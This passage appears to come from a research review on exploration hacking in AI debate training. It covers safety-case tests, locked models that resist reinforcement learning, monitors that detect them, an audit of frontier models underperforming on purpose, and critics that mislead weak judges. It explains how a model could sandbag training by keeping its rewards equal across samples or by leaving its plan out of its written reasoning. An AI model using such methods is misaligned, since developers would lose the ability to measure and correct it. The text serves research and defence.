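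Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, might provide a heuristic explanation, a formal account of why a model behaves as it does that a computer can check but that falls short of a proof. The developers would use it to judge whether training stopped because the debaters ran out of better arguments or because they failed to explore. An explanation that attributes the critic's silence to detecting no flaw would be reassuring. But an explanation could mislead the developers by fitting ordinary debates well while leaving out a rule that operates only in rare ones. No one can yet produce heuristic explanations for large models, and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, still includes the question of how to formalise heuristic arguments.

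Another proposal uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that relates a model's behaviour to the shape of its training loss around its current weights. Developers would perturb the weights slightly and infer whether some additional training data would have an outsized effect on reward. If a few examples about encoded file names would sharply improve the critic, it has probably been avoiding something it could easily learn. Finding no such data would be reassuring, as long as the search covered the right kind of data. But small perturbations mostly reveal behaviour close to the current weights, and a rebuttal that the critic makes only under some unusual condition may be far from them. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on this agenda, Pfau hoped for training methods with evidence that no exploration-hacking policy lies close to equilibrium, and said researchers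 were "pretty far from such results".

Model organisms provide less direct evidence. Researchers build models that resist training, as Jang and colleagues have since done, and test which techniques force them to explore. If a technique reliably broke the resistance of many different model organisms, developers could argue that it would probably also stop exploration hacking in their own model. This inference depends on how closely the model organisms resemble a model that devised its own reasons and methods for holding back. Such a model might be subtler or clumsier than any that researchers trained.

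### Training one debater against a frozen opponent

The remaining candidate needs no new theory. The developers freeze one debater's weights and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, Buhl and colleagues count that as evidence that the debater was not exploration hacking.

The test estimates how far the debaters are from equilibrium. Let u(a, b) be the proposer's average reward when the proposer plays policy a and the critic plays policy b. With the proposer frozen, the most that a better critic could take from it is

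u(a, b) − min over b′ of u(a, b′).

At an equilibrium this is zero. Further training may not find the best b′, so apart from sampling noise, the measured drop can only understate the true drop. A large drop shows that the critic had been missing something, but a small one may only mean that the training didn't find a better b′.

Suppose a set of 1,000 test debates about programs includes 200 about file servers. At first, the critic wins half of the 800 ordinary debates and none of the file-server debates, or 40% overall. The developers then freeze the proposer, train the critic for another 20,000 debates with the same mix of programs, and rerun the 1,000 test debates.

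| Critic during the extra training | Wins in 800 ordinary debates | Wins in 200 file-server debates | Critic's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, and the file servers have holes | 420 | 180 | 60% |
| Tries, and the file servers are secure | 420 | 0 | 42% |
| Withholds, and the file servers have holes | 420 | 0 | 42% |

A rise from 40% to 60% would mean that the original run had stopped too early. The developers would see a rise to only 42% if the file servers were secure, but also if the critic knew about the holes and kept quiet. If that critic makes the rebuttal one time in a million, there is only a 0.4% chance that it appears at least once in the 4,000 extra debates about file servers. A small rise is therefore reassuring only if the debater is trying during training. In the sketch, both debaters are the same model, so if one has a reason to hold back, the other probably does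 too.

The developers could swap the roles and train the proposer against a frozen critic to check for arguments that the proposer has left unused, but this has the same problem. They could train a different model as the critic, one unlikely to share the proposer's aims, but it might be too weak to find the hole. They could also plant a flaw and check that the critic reports it. That would show that the critic can try, but a selective critic might report the planted flaw and still not report the holes it cares about.

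A drop in the frozen debater's reward can also be misleading. The critic may have learned to impress the judge with spurious complaints, or to exploit a quirk of this opponent. Some drop is also to be expected even if the debater wasn't holding back. A commenter on the forum version predicted that more reinforcement learning will always make debaters somewhat better, so the curve would never completely flatten. Developers would then have to decide how much improvement to expect from a debater that was already using what it knew.

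### Searching for the argument directly

Researchers could look for the missing argument instead of estimating how much reward a debater is missing. In *Eliciting bad contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) consider a model that behaves well in one context and "knows" of a related context in which it would behave badly, in the sense that it would describe that context if it were honest. The task is to find the second context given the first. In debate, a bad context could be the transcript so far plus a counterargument that the debaters systematically avoid. It is bad for whoever is winning because the counterargument would reverse the outcome.

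Researchers can use what the search finds without trusting the search method, because they can add the proposed argument to the transcript, let the debate continue and see whether the verdict changes. In the file-server debate, a search that produced the request "%2e%2e%2fpasswords" would have found the rebuttal, regardless of why the critic left it out. If the search is resource-intensive, Irving, Bloom and Korbak suggest running it occasionally and training the debaters, or a classifier, on the results. The developers would then have examples of rebuttals that the debaters never produce on their own.

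A search that turns up nothing is much weaker evidence, because the method may have missed the argument. Irving, Bloom and Korbak expect to need white-box methods and wrote in January 2025 that none worked yet. They also acknowledged that the idea arguably assumes a solution to a large part of the alignment problem, but thought it useful to restate that problem so concretely.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a find. With enough optimisation, a searcher can often discover a string of odd characters that makes a model say almost anything. In a debate, such a string might flip the verdict by jailbreaking the opponent or the judge without exposing any flaw. Irving, Bloom and Korbak think there is a sensible distinction between jailbreaks and genuine bad contexts but found it hard to define. Requiring the added text to read like ordinary argument would exclude the crudest cases.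 *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that modify prompts to elicit particular behaviours, scores how strongly a method elicits the behaviour and how fluent the resulting text is. Existing methods struggled to do well on both, though two improvements to one of them achieved a good balance.

### Why the authors are hopeful

Buhl and colleagues are optimistic about exploration guarantees because the problem is comparatively well defined. To show directly that a model isn't scheming, developers would need to say what scheming is and how it would appear in a network's weights. An exploration guarantee concerns only reward on a known objective, so a critic fails the same test whether it stays silent to protect a hole, colludes with a copy of itself or got stuck by accident. In the forum discussion, one author gave this as the sketch's answer to the worry about collusion.

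This works only if the reward is trustworthy. If confident nonsense about encryption can fool the judge, a debater that has explored everything will have found that nonsense and will use it whenever it wins. An exploration guarantee would certify that the debater had found it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. The judge in their sketch is a model that simulates human judgements, and it might misreport them on purpose. They hope to show that a judge can be too limited to do this, but are unsure whether the argument would hold for a capable one.

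The commenter who doubted that training gains would ever level off also objected that a guarantee covering every case would have to cover even a model that knows an arbitrary password. On this view, making sure that a model will disclose anything we could verify is almost as hard as aligning it, so the sketch moves most of the difficulty into one assumption. This seems right about a universal guarantee. But the commenter also thought that handling some kinds of exploration hacking, at some levels of ability, was very doable. A guarantee limited to those cases might be enough for a slightly superhuman model doing low-stakes work. The safety case would then have to state those limits and give evidence that the model falls within them.

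Theoretical work on these questions now continues partly outside government, at Resolution, an alignment organisation where Irving is one of the scientific leaders. UK AISI's list of open problems includes a more ambitious goal than any of the six candidates, a debate protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking. One suggestion in the list is to let debaters propose extensions to answers that are correct but not the best available. This would give a debater another chance to earn reward for something it had left out, but only if it then chose to say it.

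## Language models built to resist reinforcement learning

Buhl and colleagues suggested using model organisms to find out which techniques force a model to explore. That requires models that ordinary training fails to correct. Jang and colleagues built such models and published the work in April 2026. Each model worked alone on biology questions or programming tasks, without an opponent or a judge. The experiments test whether a language model can keep withholding its abilities during reinforcement learning at all, which must be possible before a debater can do it. The work grew out of a 2025 workshop paper by Braun, Jang and colleagues, *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*.

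### What counts as exploration hacking

Suppose developers hope that training will lead to some set of policies, Π*. For a prompt x, Jang and colleagues define the target responses as those that at least one of these policies gives with probability α or more:

T*(x) = {τ : sup over π in Π* of π(τ | x) ≥ α}.

A model outside Π* is exploration hacking if it systematically under-samples target responses and has a latent capability to produce them. Systematic under-sampling means that, on a non-negligible share of the training prompts, the model gives target responses so rarely that they almost never appear during training. The model shows latent capability if it gives target responses often when the prompt is slightly different or after a small change to its weights. Jang and colleagues call these two signs of latent capability heuristics and invite better ones.

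The file-server critic meets the first condition if it almost never mentions that the program checks a file name before decoding it. It meets the second if it readily explains the problem when asked to review the same code outside a debate. Neither condition requires a motive, although the informal definition requires the model to act strategically. A critic that could make the objection but has never happened to sample it would meet both conditions. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's written reasoning.

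Jang and colleagues distinguish three types of exploration hacking. In complete under-exploration, the model avoids high-reward responses entirely, so the reward curve stays flat and the developers may conclude that the model can't learn the task. Such a critic would approve every file server that has a security hole. In self-play, the model's total reward is always zero, so the developers would notice the flat curve only if they plotted the critic's reward on file servers separately.

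In instrumental partial under-exploration, the model's reward rises but stays well below what it could reach. The critic might complain about missing error messages, win some debates that way, and never get to the decoding. Its reward would rise and then level off, much as in a normal run.

In terminal partial under-exploration, a model may earn as much reward as an honest one, but it picks its high-reward responses so that training reinforces something it prefers. For example, if the judge rewards a critic only for exposing flaws, the critic could expose every flaw and always recommend a repair that introduces another. This critic gives up no reward, so the exploration guarantee that Buhl and colleagues want would not exclude it. Jang and colleagues acknowledge disagreement about whether this type counts as exploration hacking. The models they built all underperform, so their experiments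 provide no evidence about it.

### Why a group of equal rewards teaches nothing

The team used GRPO for all of the reinforcement learning meant to recover the lost performance. GRPO gives each response in a group sampled for the same prompt an "advantage", which determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε).

Here Rᵢ is the reward of response i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If four responses from a critic earn 0, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The response that earned 1 gets an advantage of about 1.5, and the others get about −0.5. If all four earn 0, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty affects the weights.

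This can happen even when the replies differ. The critic learns nothing from four differently worded approvals of the file server if all four lose. Jang and colleagues found that, as a side effect, a locked model's outputs on programming tasks were more varied in wording than the original model's, both within a response and between responses to the same prompt. A developer who tracked only text variety would have thought the model was exploring well.

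### The tasks and the controls

Every locked model started as Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Two of the four benchmarks test knowledge that developers would consider dangerous. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. The other two represent useful work that a misaligned model might avoid doing for its developers. BigCodeBench has 1,140 programming tasks, with an average of 5.6 automatic tests each, and KernelBench requires fast code for graphics processors.

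Some models underperformed on a whole benchmark, while others did so only when the prompt contained a cue suggesting a safety evaluation. The second design has a built-in control, because a model that does well without the cue still has the ability. The team also gave some unlocked models the same reinforcement learning, to confirm that the training could improve a model that wasn't resisting. For BigCodeBench, they used separate sets of problems to lock the model, to try to recover its performance and to run the final test.

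| Task | How the model held back | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Instructions only, no examples | Suppressed | Back to normal within 100 steps |
| KernelBench | Locked | Suppressed | Well below normal for over 500 steps |
| WMDP-Bio | Locked to choose any wrong answer | 25% correct | Over 50% correct |
| WMDP-Bio | Locked to choose the shortest answer | Near 25% correct | No improvement |
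| BigCodeBench, with cue | Weakly locked | Suppressed | Two to three times the starting score |
| BigCodeBench, with cue | Strongly locked | About 20% of tests passed | Training curve stayed flat |
| BigCodeBench | Instructions only | 5–11% of tasks solved | 17–21% after 150 steps, still rising |

Without the cue, the locked BigCodeBench model passed about 65% of the tests, the same as the unlocked model. The weak and strong versions differed only in the amount of fine-tuning (40 steps or 180), and the pattern held across several training settings. The strongly locked models still improved somewhat with the cue, gaining about as many points on the final test as they did without it. They had far more room to improve with the cue, but achieved little of that possible improvement.

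The models that only had instructions lost their resistance in most cases. On KernelBench, adding three worked examples of underperformance to the instructions made the model much more resistant, though still less so than the locked one. On BigCodeBench, the examples did not increase resistance, but the instructed models had still recovered less than half of the normal rate of about 50% when the run ended, so instructions can delay recovery. These results are relevant to Brown and colleagues' self-play experiment, in which the debaters also held back under instructions.

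### Why the simpler rule survived

The two WMDP-Bio models show that a consistent way of failing can matter more for resisting reinforcement learning than how reliably the model follows it. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the wrong-answer model's performance, even though that model followed its strategy 95% of the time. The shortest-answer model did not improve, although it followed its rule only 80% of the time.

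A rough calculation suggests why. These runs used groups of four answers. If each answer has an independent 25% chance of being right, 68% of groups contain both right and wrong answers, and the model learns from all of those groups. Suppose instead that a model picks the shortest option 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. When the shortest option is wrong, only 24% of groups contain a right answer. When it is right, every answer that departs from the rule is wrong, so training strengthens the rule.

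Larger groups include more departures from the model's usual behavior. Performance recovered faster overall with groups of eight, and in one run the shortest-answer model stopped resisting after roughly 500 steps.

The shortest-answer model lost about three quarters of the available reward and still did not improve. Training pushes a model away from a low-reward policy only when the model sometimes does something better on the same prompt. A critic that approves every program may therefore not be easy to correct, even though it loses so many debates.

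### One test or several

Jang and colleagues found it harder to build resistant models for the programming tasks than for multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, but a program can pass only some of its tests. Even when a model is trying to fail, its programs for one task may pass different numbers of tests, so GRPO can reinforce the ones that pass more.

A saboteur has to make its programs score equally badly, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so even small differences in reward can be enough to train the model. Suppose the reward is the share of tests passed and a task has six tests. If three programs fail every test and a fourth passes one, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.17, but the advantages are about −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, the same as if the fourth program had passed every test.

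Jang and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer fine-grained rewards when they use reinforcement learning to measure a model's abilities. This seems reasonable, but they compared different tasks, and writing a plausible broken program is also harder than choosing a wrong multiple-choice answer. The strongly locked models still resisted on both programming benchmarks.

Debate verdicts usually resemble multiple choice, since the critic either wins or loses. Developers could instead reward the critic according to the judge's stated probability that the program is insecure. A vague question about unusual characters that raised this probability from 3% to 5% would then earn some reward, and further training might lead the critic to make the full objection. However, GRPO would also amplify a two-point difference caused by irrelevant wording.

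### A locked model that learned selectively

In the most elaborate experiment, the models answered WMDP-Bio questions with a simulated search tool. The locked model ran searches too general to help when it saw a tag marking an evaluation. Reinforcement learning improved the unlocked model's accuracy with and without the tag. The locked model's accuracy rose without the tag but fell with it, even though the model learned to search more often.

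Jang and colleagues describe this as getting worse under training pressure. Accuracy did fall, but the reward also included a smaller bonus for using the tool, so the model's total reward may have risen. The suppression was also fairly mild at the start, when the locked model got 80% of the tagged questions right, compared with 98% for an unlocked model after reinforcement learning. The experiment is better evidence that a model can learn in one context but not in another than that it can hide most of what it knows.

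### Detecting the locked models

The team first tried using a second language model, GPT-5-mini, as a monitor that scored how suspicious each response looked. One version of the monitor could read the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The other, an action-only monitor, saw only what the model did, such as its final code and a short justification, or its searches and answer. The comparison group were smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, that did badly because they were less capable.

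Both versions of the monitor reliably distinguished the locked models from the weak ones when given detailed instructions about what to look for. With only general guidance, separation was slightly worse on BigCodeBench, and the action-only monitor could not reliably distinguish the models on WMDP-Bio. In their conference slides, Jang and colleagues rank action-only monitors as less reliable than those that read the reasoning.

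Reading the models' reasoning worked well for detection because these models openly wrote about their plan to underperform. Jang and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that exploration hacking is easy to detect, since future models may carry out such a plan without writing it down.

An action-only monitor would probably be worse at detecting a silent critic than a sabotaged program or an evasive search. The program contains a bug, and the search contains a query that an expert can recognise as useless, but a critic that approves the file server may write only a short approval that a weaker critic would also have written.

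In weight noising, the researchers add random noise to the part of the weights changed by fine-tuning and measure how accuracy changes, which requires no judgement about the text. Noise normally makes a model worse, but on BigCodeBench, moderate noise improved the locked model's performance when the cue was present. Performance collapsed at higher noise levels. The noise seems to have damaged the model's tendency to fail before it damaged its ability to program.

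On WMDP-Bio, accuracy with the tag was close to accuracy without it at low noise, but collapsed sooner as the noise increased. Jang and colleagues count this pattern too as a signature of exploration hacking. But a developer testing an unfamiliar model would not know which pattern to expect, or have matched prompts with and without the cue. The improvement on BigCodeBench is more persuasive evidence, because adding noise to a model's weights would be unlikely to give it an ability it lacked.

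### Recovery from good examples

The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, which does not depend on exploration. For the search task, they used 2,560 examples of honest behaviour, half of them with the evaluation tag. Ten training steps raised accuracy on tagged questions from 80% to 98%. Performance on VCT reached the unlocked model's level within 60 steps.

The BigCodeBench result is more relevant to debate because the examples came from a weaker model. The team took solutions from Qwen3-4B, which the cue did not affect, and kept the half that passed the most tests, about 5,000 in all. The weakly locked model recovered its normal performance in about 80 steps and the strongly locked one in about 100. Since the 14-billion-parameter model returned to its own normal level, the examples seem mostly to have stopped it from underperforming rather than taught it new skills. Earlier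 password-locked models had also responded to fine-tuning on good examples.

Jang and colleagues call their assumptions optimistic. The smaller model was competent at the task and reasoned in a similar style, and they note that one with a pass rate of around 5% would have produced far fewer good examples. In debate, a weaker critic could supply examples of pointing out only the simpler flaws, and it is an open question whether training on those examples would make the stronger model reveal the harder ones.

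### Whether frontier models do this unprompted

The locked models held back because researchers had trained them to. To find out whether other models might do so on their own, Jang and colleagues divided exploration hacking into five steps. The model has to realise that it is in training, be inclined to reason strategically, work out an effective strategy, act on it, and keep following it despite reinforcement learning. Their audit examined the middle three steps and involved no training.

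In the first set of tests, the researchers varied how much help they gave a model. With minimal help, they told it only that it was undergoing reinforcement learning. With partial help, they also encouraged it to think about what that implied. With full help, they also gave it the strategy of underperforming. Another language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4, read the responses and judged the motive. A wrong answer counted as exploration hacking only if the tested model gave it mainly to avoid changes to its weights.

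On WMDP, the average rate across 11 models was 0.2% with minimal or partial help and 7.1% with full help. On VCT, it was zero with minimal or partial help and 2.4% with full help. With full help, accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the full condition told the models to underperform, so it mainly measures whether they can carry out the plan.

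More often, models underperformed because the questions looked harmful. A debater could underperform for the same reason, without trying to influence training. For example, a critic might refuse to write out the request that breaks the file server because it looks like an attack, and the judge would still not see the rebuttal.

A third test asked models to pick the best of four filters for harmful content while playing a character who thinks AI safety measures slow progress. The rate rose from 1.7% to 3.7% and then to 13.8% as the help increased, though Gemini 3.0 Pro's high score came partly from open role-play. A longer description of the character lowered the rate with full help to 4.0%, apparently because more models stopped believing the scenario.

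Models engaged in exploration hacking more often when they found the information themselves. Twelve models worked on VCT questions with neutral instructions and could read files about their training. They engaged in exploration hacking in 17.9% of trials with minimal information, 18.8% with partial information and 23.3% with full information. Jang and colleagues call this somewhat higher than in the earlier tests, which seems an understatement, since the corresponding VCT averages were between zero and 2.4%. Rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 80% in the minimal condition, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that frontier models do not exploration hack spontaneously. However, each model had only 20 trials per condition, and Claude Sonnet 4 also classified the responses.

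The paper identifies the inclination to act as the bottleneck for many models. With full information, Claude Opus 4.5 read the files in 65% of trials and reasoned strategically in 45%, but acted on that reasoning in only 5%. Resisting real training would take much more consistency than any of these tests required. A model that deliberately failed 80% of the time and succeeded otherwise would produce mixed rewards in 83% of groups of eight, and training would probably correct it quickly. Newer models have also replaced those in the audit, so its rates may already be out of date.

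### What carries over to debate

The result that applies best to debate training is that reinforcement learning can run for hundreds of steps without recovering an ability that the model still has. This shows that the gap Buhl and colleagues left between a flat reward curve and a global equilibrium is real. The mechanism should also carry over, since a critic's replies to one argument can all lose.

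It is much less clear how often this would happen in practice. Jang and colleagues report that training models to resist reliably took careful design and many attempts, and they tested only one family of models with one implementation of GRPO. They suspect that PPO, an older algorithm that estimates expected reward with a separate network, would be harder to resist, but they have not compared the two. Nobody has shown that a model could develop such stable resistance without researchers training it to do so.

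*A Conceptual Framework for Exploration Hacking*, a post the team published before the paper, lists debate among the open problems. It describes a hypothetical coalition of misaligned debaters that avoid valid counterarguments to dangerous claims. The locked models never had to coordinate with other models, and their tasks did not adapt to their failures. A debate opponent changes during training and may make an argument that draws useful replies from a critic that has been withholding them. The changing opponent also makes the rewards vary, since the same weak reply may win against one version of the argument and lose against another. That variation gives GRPO a training signal, but it helps only if the better-rewarded replies are closer to the missing rebuttal.

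The scoring was also more reliable than a debate judge is likely to be. An automatic check rewarded a locked model when it gave the right answer by mistake, whereas a critic that gives a correct rebuttal by mistake is rewarded only if the judge recognises that it is correct.

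## Critics trained under weak judges

Two research groups have provided a baseline by training ordinary debaters under weak judges. Brown, Kirch and colleagues then trained a critic they had built to defer, and varied how often the judge penalised it.

### Ordinary debaters and a weaker judge

For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The proposer writes a solution, the critic writes a short critique, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. Both debaters can reason privately first. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stay fixed. It can solve about 67% of the test problems itself, and the debater starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes it. The judge votes eight times on each debate.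 The proposer's reward is the share of votes it receives, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. The team used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

For comparison, the team trained the same model alone against the same judge. They also trained it with a reward for matching the correct answer, as an approximate ceiling. On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% for the model alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two peaks:

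(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

That 45% of the gap is only about two percentage points, and a quarter of the problems still had wrong answers. The ceiling also comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of its reported interval, those two points would be about two thirds of the gap.

The team cares more about what happened after the peak, when the model trained alone got worse and the debate-trained one did not. The model trained alone had learned to write comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, nearly all of them did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop such a run, so staying at the peak is probably worth more than raising it by two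 points.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a starker case on school mathematics problems. Training a small model against a judge, with no opponent, raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the researchers used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge did not become more lenient.

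DeepMind's critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, because conceding earned it less reward than attacking. Zero-sum rewards can evidently train a critic to stop conceding if nobody has designed it to keep doing so.

Training rewards can also override some instructions to do badly. The team told proposers to give wrong answers, but training brought their accuracy back to about its usual peak, with or without a critic. One early response included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In a run with a weakened judge, the team also told the critic to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. At first, this critic missed blatant errors or conceded to flawed mathematics. Later it invented errors, and training did not correct this because the judge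 believed the critic. The rewards seem to have discouraged following the instruction only where doing so lost debates.

### Winning without finding a flaw

Critics also learned to win with spurious objections without being told to mislead. In preliminary runs, critiques kept getting longer until the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed, so the team limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. Within those limits, the critic pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters.

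A post introducing *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the ideal critic to a motivated defence attorney. The critic may even lie, because its purpose is to make the proposer's first answer more reliable, and developers would discard it and deploy only the proposer. This is reasonable if the critic's attacks include the ones the proposer most needs to face, but a word limit can exclude some of them. The file-server critic could explain the order of checking and decoding in 50 words, while a critic that had found a subtle mistake in a long proof might need several hundred.

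Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on competition mathematics in a similar way, but their critics misled the judge more. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the proposer's accuracy rose while the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques. The critic came to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates, the critic agreed with the proposer at first, then denounced the solution in its final turn. The critic also came to mislead a stronger judge, but more slowly.

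Brown and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that adding rounds lowers accuracy. The judge's accuracy fell sharply in the longer debates, but the proposer still improved over training, apparently because better solutions were still more likely to succeed even with a hostile judge. The published curves come from one random seed, so they are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

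DeepMind's team found that an extra turn had the opposite effect, at least with a weak enough judge. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. This judge performed best when the proposer could answer the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. The extra turn made no difference with the ordinary judge.

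The disagreement may come from who spoke last. DeepMind's extra turn let the proposer speak last, while Wells and colleagues' longer debates still ended with the critic. The DeepMind team points to another difference, which is that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real flaws to find and would have to win by other means.

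*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested untrained debaters on code and logic problems and found that removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference. A critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its statements as claims to check. Two of the five model pairings did not meet these conditions. In those two, debate gave no benefit, and the judge checked the answers much less often once a critic had spoken.

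A weak judge can also fail to reward a critic for being right. DeepMind's team froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the correct answers to set its rewards. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The team suspects that the judge's votes were too noisy or that its verdicts were too hard to change. Under these conditions, the critic gets little reward for accurate criticism, and if it already tends to withhold information, training gives it little incentive to stop.

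### A critic that defers on health questions

Brown and colleagues built such a critic from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only model trained in their setup. In each debate, a proposer answers a question from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The proposer lies on a randomly chosen half of the questions and tells the truth on the rest. The critic then agrees or disagrees, and the debate ends.

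Before reinforcement learning, the team locked the critic to defer on health questions. They told the original model not to be critical of health claims, collected its responses, and fine-tuned it on them with the instruction removed. This trained the critic to defer without being told to, but gave it no reason for deferring. Unlike some of Jang and colleagues' locked models, this critic learned from its own outputs and had no training in reasoning about whether it was being evaluated.

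The team kept only questions that the critic answered correctly when asked directly, so when the critic agreed with a lie, it could generally have given the right answer. But the filter used one answer per question, and a model guessing among four options would pass it a quarter of the time, so the critic may have guessed the answers to some of the remaining questions.

The judge follows a fixed rule:

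| Proposer's answer | Critic's verdict | Reward on health questions | Reward on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Agree | 1 | 1 |
| True | Disagree | 0 | 0 |
| False | Disagree | 1 | 1 |
| False | Agree | 0 with probability c, otherwise 1 | 0 |

The judge's strength, c, is the probability that it penalises the critic for deferring to a health lie, drawn independently each time. A judge with c = 1 penalises every such deferral, and a judge with c = 0.1 penalises one in ten on average. The critic can't do well by always disagreeing, because disagreeing earns no reward when the proposer is truthful.

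On a health lie, the critic earns 1 for disagreeing. For agreeing, it earns on average

(1 − c) × 1 + c × 0 = 1 − c,

so the expected gain from the correct verdict is 1 − (1 − c) = c. Because the reward is always 0 or 1, squaring it changes nothing, and the variance of the reward for agreeing is

(1 − c) − (1 − c)² = c(1 − c).

The correct verdict is the best choice at every value of c the team used. A weak judge here never favors deference over honesty, so its weakness is milder than that of the judges that accepted spurious critiques.

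### Why the training algorithm favours recovery

Under GRPO, the critic learns nothing from a group of responses with equal rewards. This critic catches 8% of health lies when reinforcement learning begins. If groups had eight responses, about half of the groups on health lies would contain only deferrals (0.92⁸ ≈ 0.51), and with a perfect judge every response in those groups would earn zero. The critic might then keep deferring because of the algorithm, however good the judge is.

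To rule this out, the team used NGRPO, a variant that calculates each group's mean and standard deviation as if the group contained one extra response with the maximum reward (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). If all eight responses in a group earn 0, the mean becomes one ninth and each response gets a negative advantage of about a third, so training makes all of them less likely. In a group with one success, the extra response lowers the success's advantage from 2.47 to 1.76 and the failures' advantages from −0.35 to −0.50. The method therefore puts more weight on moving away from failures. To keep this from destabilising the model, NGRPO sets a tighter limit on how far a single update can lower a response's probability than on how far it can raise it.

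On AIME 2025, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, NGRPO solved 60% within 256 attempts and GRPO solved 53%, a difference of two problems. But the weak-judge experiment only requires the model to learn something from groups of attempts that all fail.

This property helps more here than it would in a full debate. The critic here can give only two verdicts, so making "agree" less likely makes "disagree" more likely. In a full debate, a critic reviewing a file server could say many things besides "the program is secure". Making that sentence less likely could just as easily lead the critic to complain about missing comments as to point out that the program checks file names before decoding them.

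NGRPO also has no effect when a weak judge rewards every response in a group, because the imaginary extra response then has the same reward as the real ones and all the advantages are again zero. At c = 0.1, with the critic catching 8% of lies, each response to a health lie earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.9, or about 0.91, so 46% of groups of eight would contain only full rewards.

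### How judge strength affected recovery

The original model caught only 56% of the lies about health, although it could usually answer the questions itself, and the locked model caught 8%. Reinforcement learning under a perfect judge raised the share caught by an unlocked control to about 90%, where it levelled off.

The locked critic learned much more slowly. Under a perfect judge, it caught 58%, 64% and 74% of health lies at the last three evaluations, and it was still improving when training stopped after 6,380 steps. Each evaluation had only about 54 lies, so the number caught rose from roughly 31 to 40. By the end, the critic had passed the original model's starting level but had not caught up with the control. Brown and colleagues conclude that the lock slowed learning without limiting the level the critic could eventually reach, which seems right for this judge.

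The gap between the locked critic and the control grew steadily as the judge got weaker (c = 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1). The control faced the same judges for the same number of steps, so a weak judge alone does not explain the gap. A critic that already disagrees with more than half of the lies gets frequent experience of disagreeing during training, while one that disagrees with 8% of them gets little.

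With a reward gap of c, recovery from the same starting point should take about 1/c times as long as with a perfect judge, by the same two-action calculation used for the file-server critic. At c = 0.1, it should take about ten times as long. The real factor could differ because NGRPO rescales rewards within each group.

The team also measured how often two language-model judges, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.3-70B, caught deference to health lies, then trained critics under each. Both judges behaved like weak rule-based judges with the same catch rate, or slightly worse. Llama-3.3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the critic, so a judge can be larger than the debater and still be weak at catching this deference.

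Brown and colleagues suggest that language-model judges did slightly worse because their errors are correlated, but they did not test this. Suppose two judges each catch half of all deferrals. One catches them at random, so the critic risks a penalty whenever it defers. The other catches every deferral about drug doses and none about diet. However long training lasts, this judge never penalizes the critic for deferring on diet questions, so the critic improves on them only if what it learns about doses carries over.

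Adding more judges might not help much if they share such blind spots. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* scored its model's answers with judges from three model families. After one round of training, all three judges accepted 255 answers where at least one had not accepted the model's earlier answer. For 117 of these, none had accepted the earlier answer. The model had trained against only one judge, but what it learned also worked on the others.

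### A smaller penalty or a noisier one

Lowering c reduces the average penalty for deferring and also changes how much the reward depends on luck. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

| Judge strength c | Expected gain from the correct verdict | Variance of the reward for deferring | Gain divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | No noise |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
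| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

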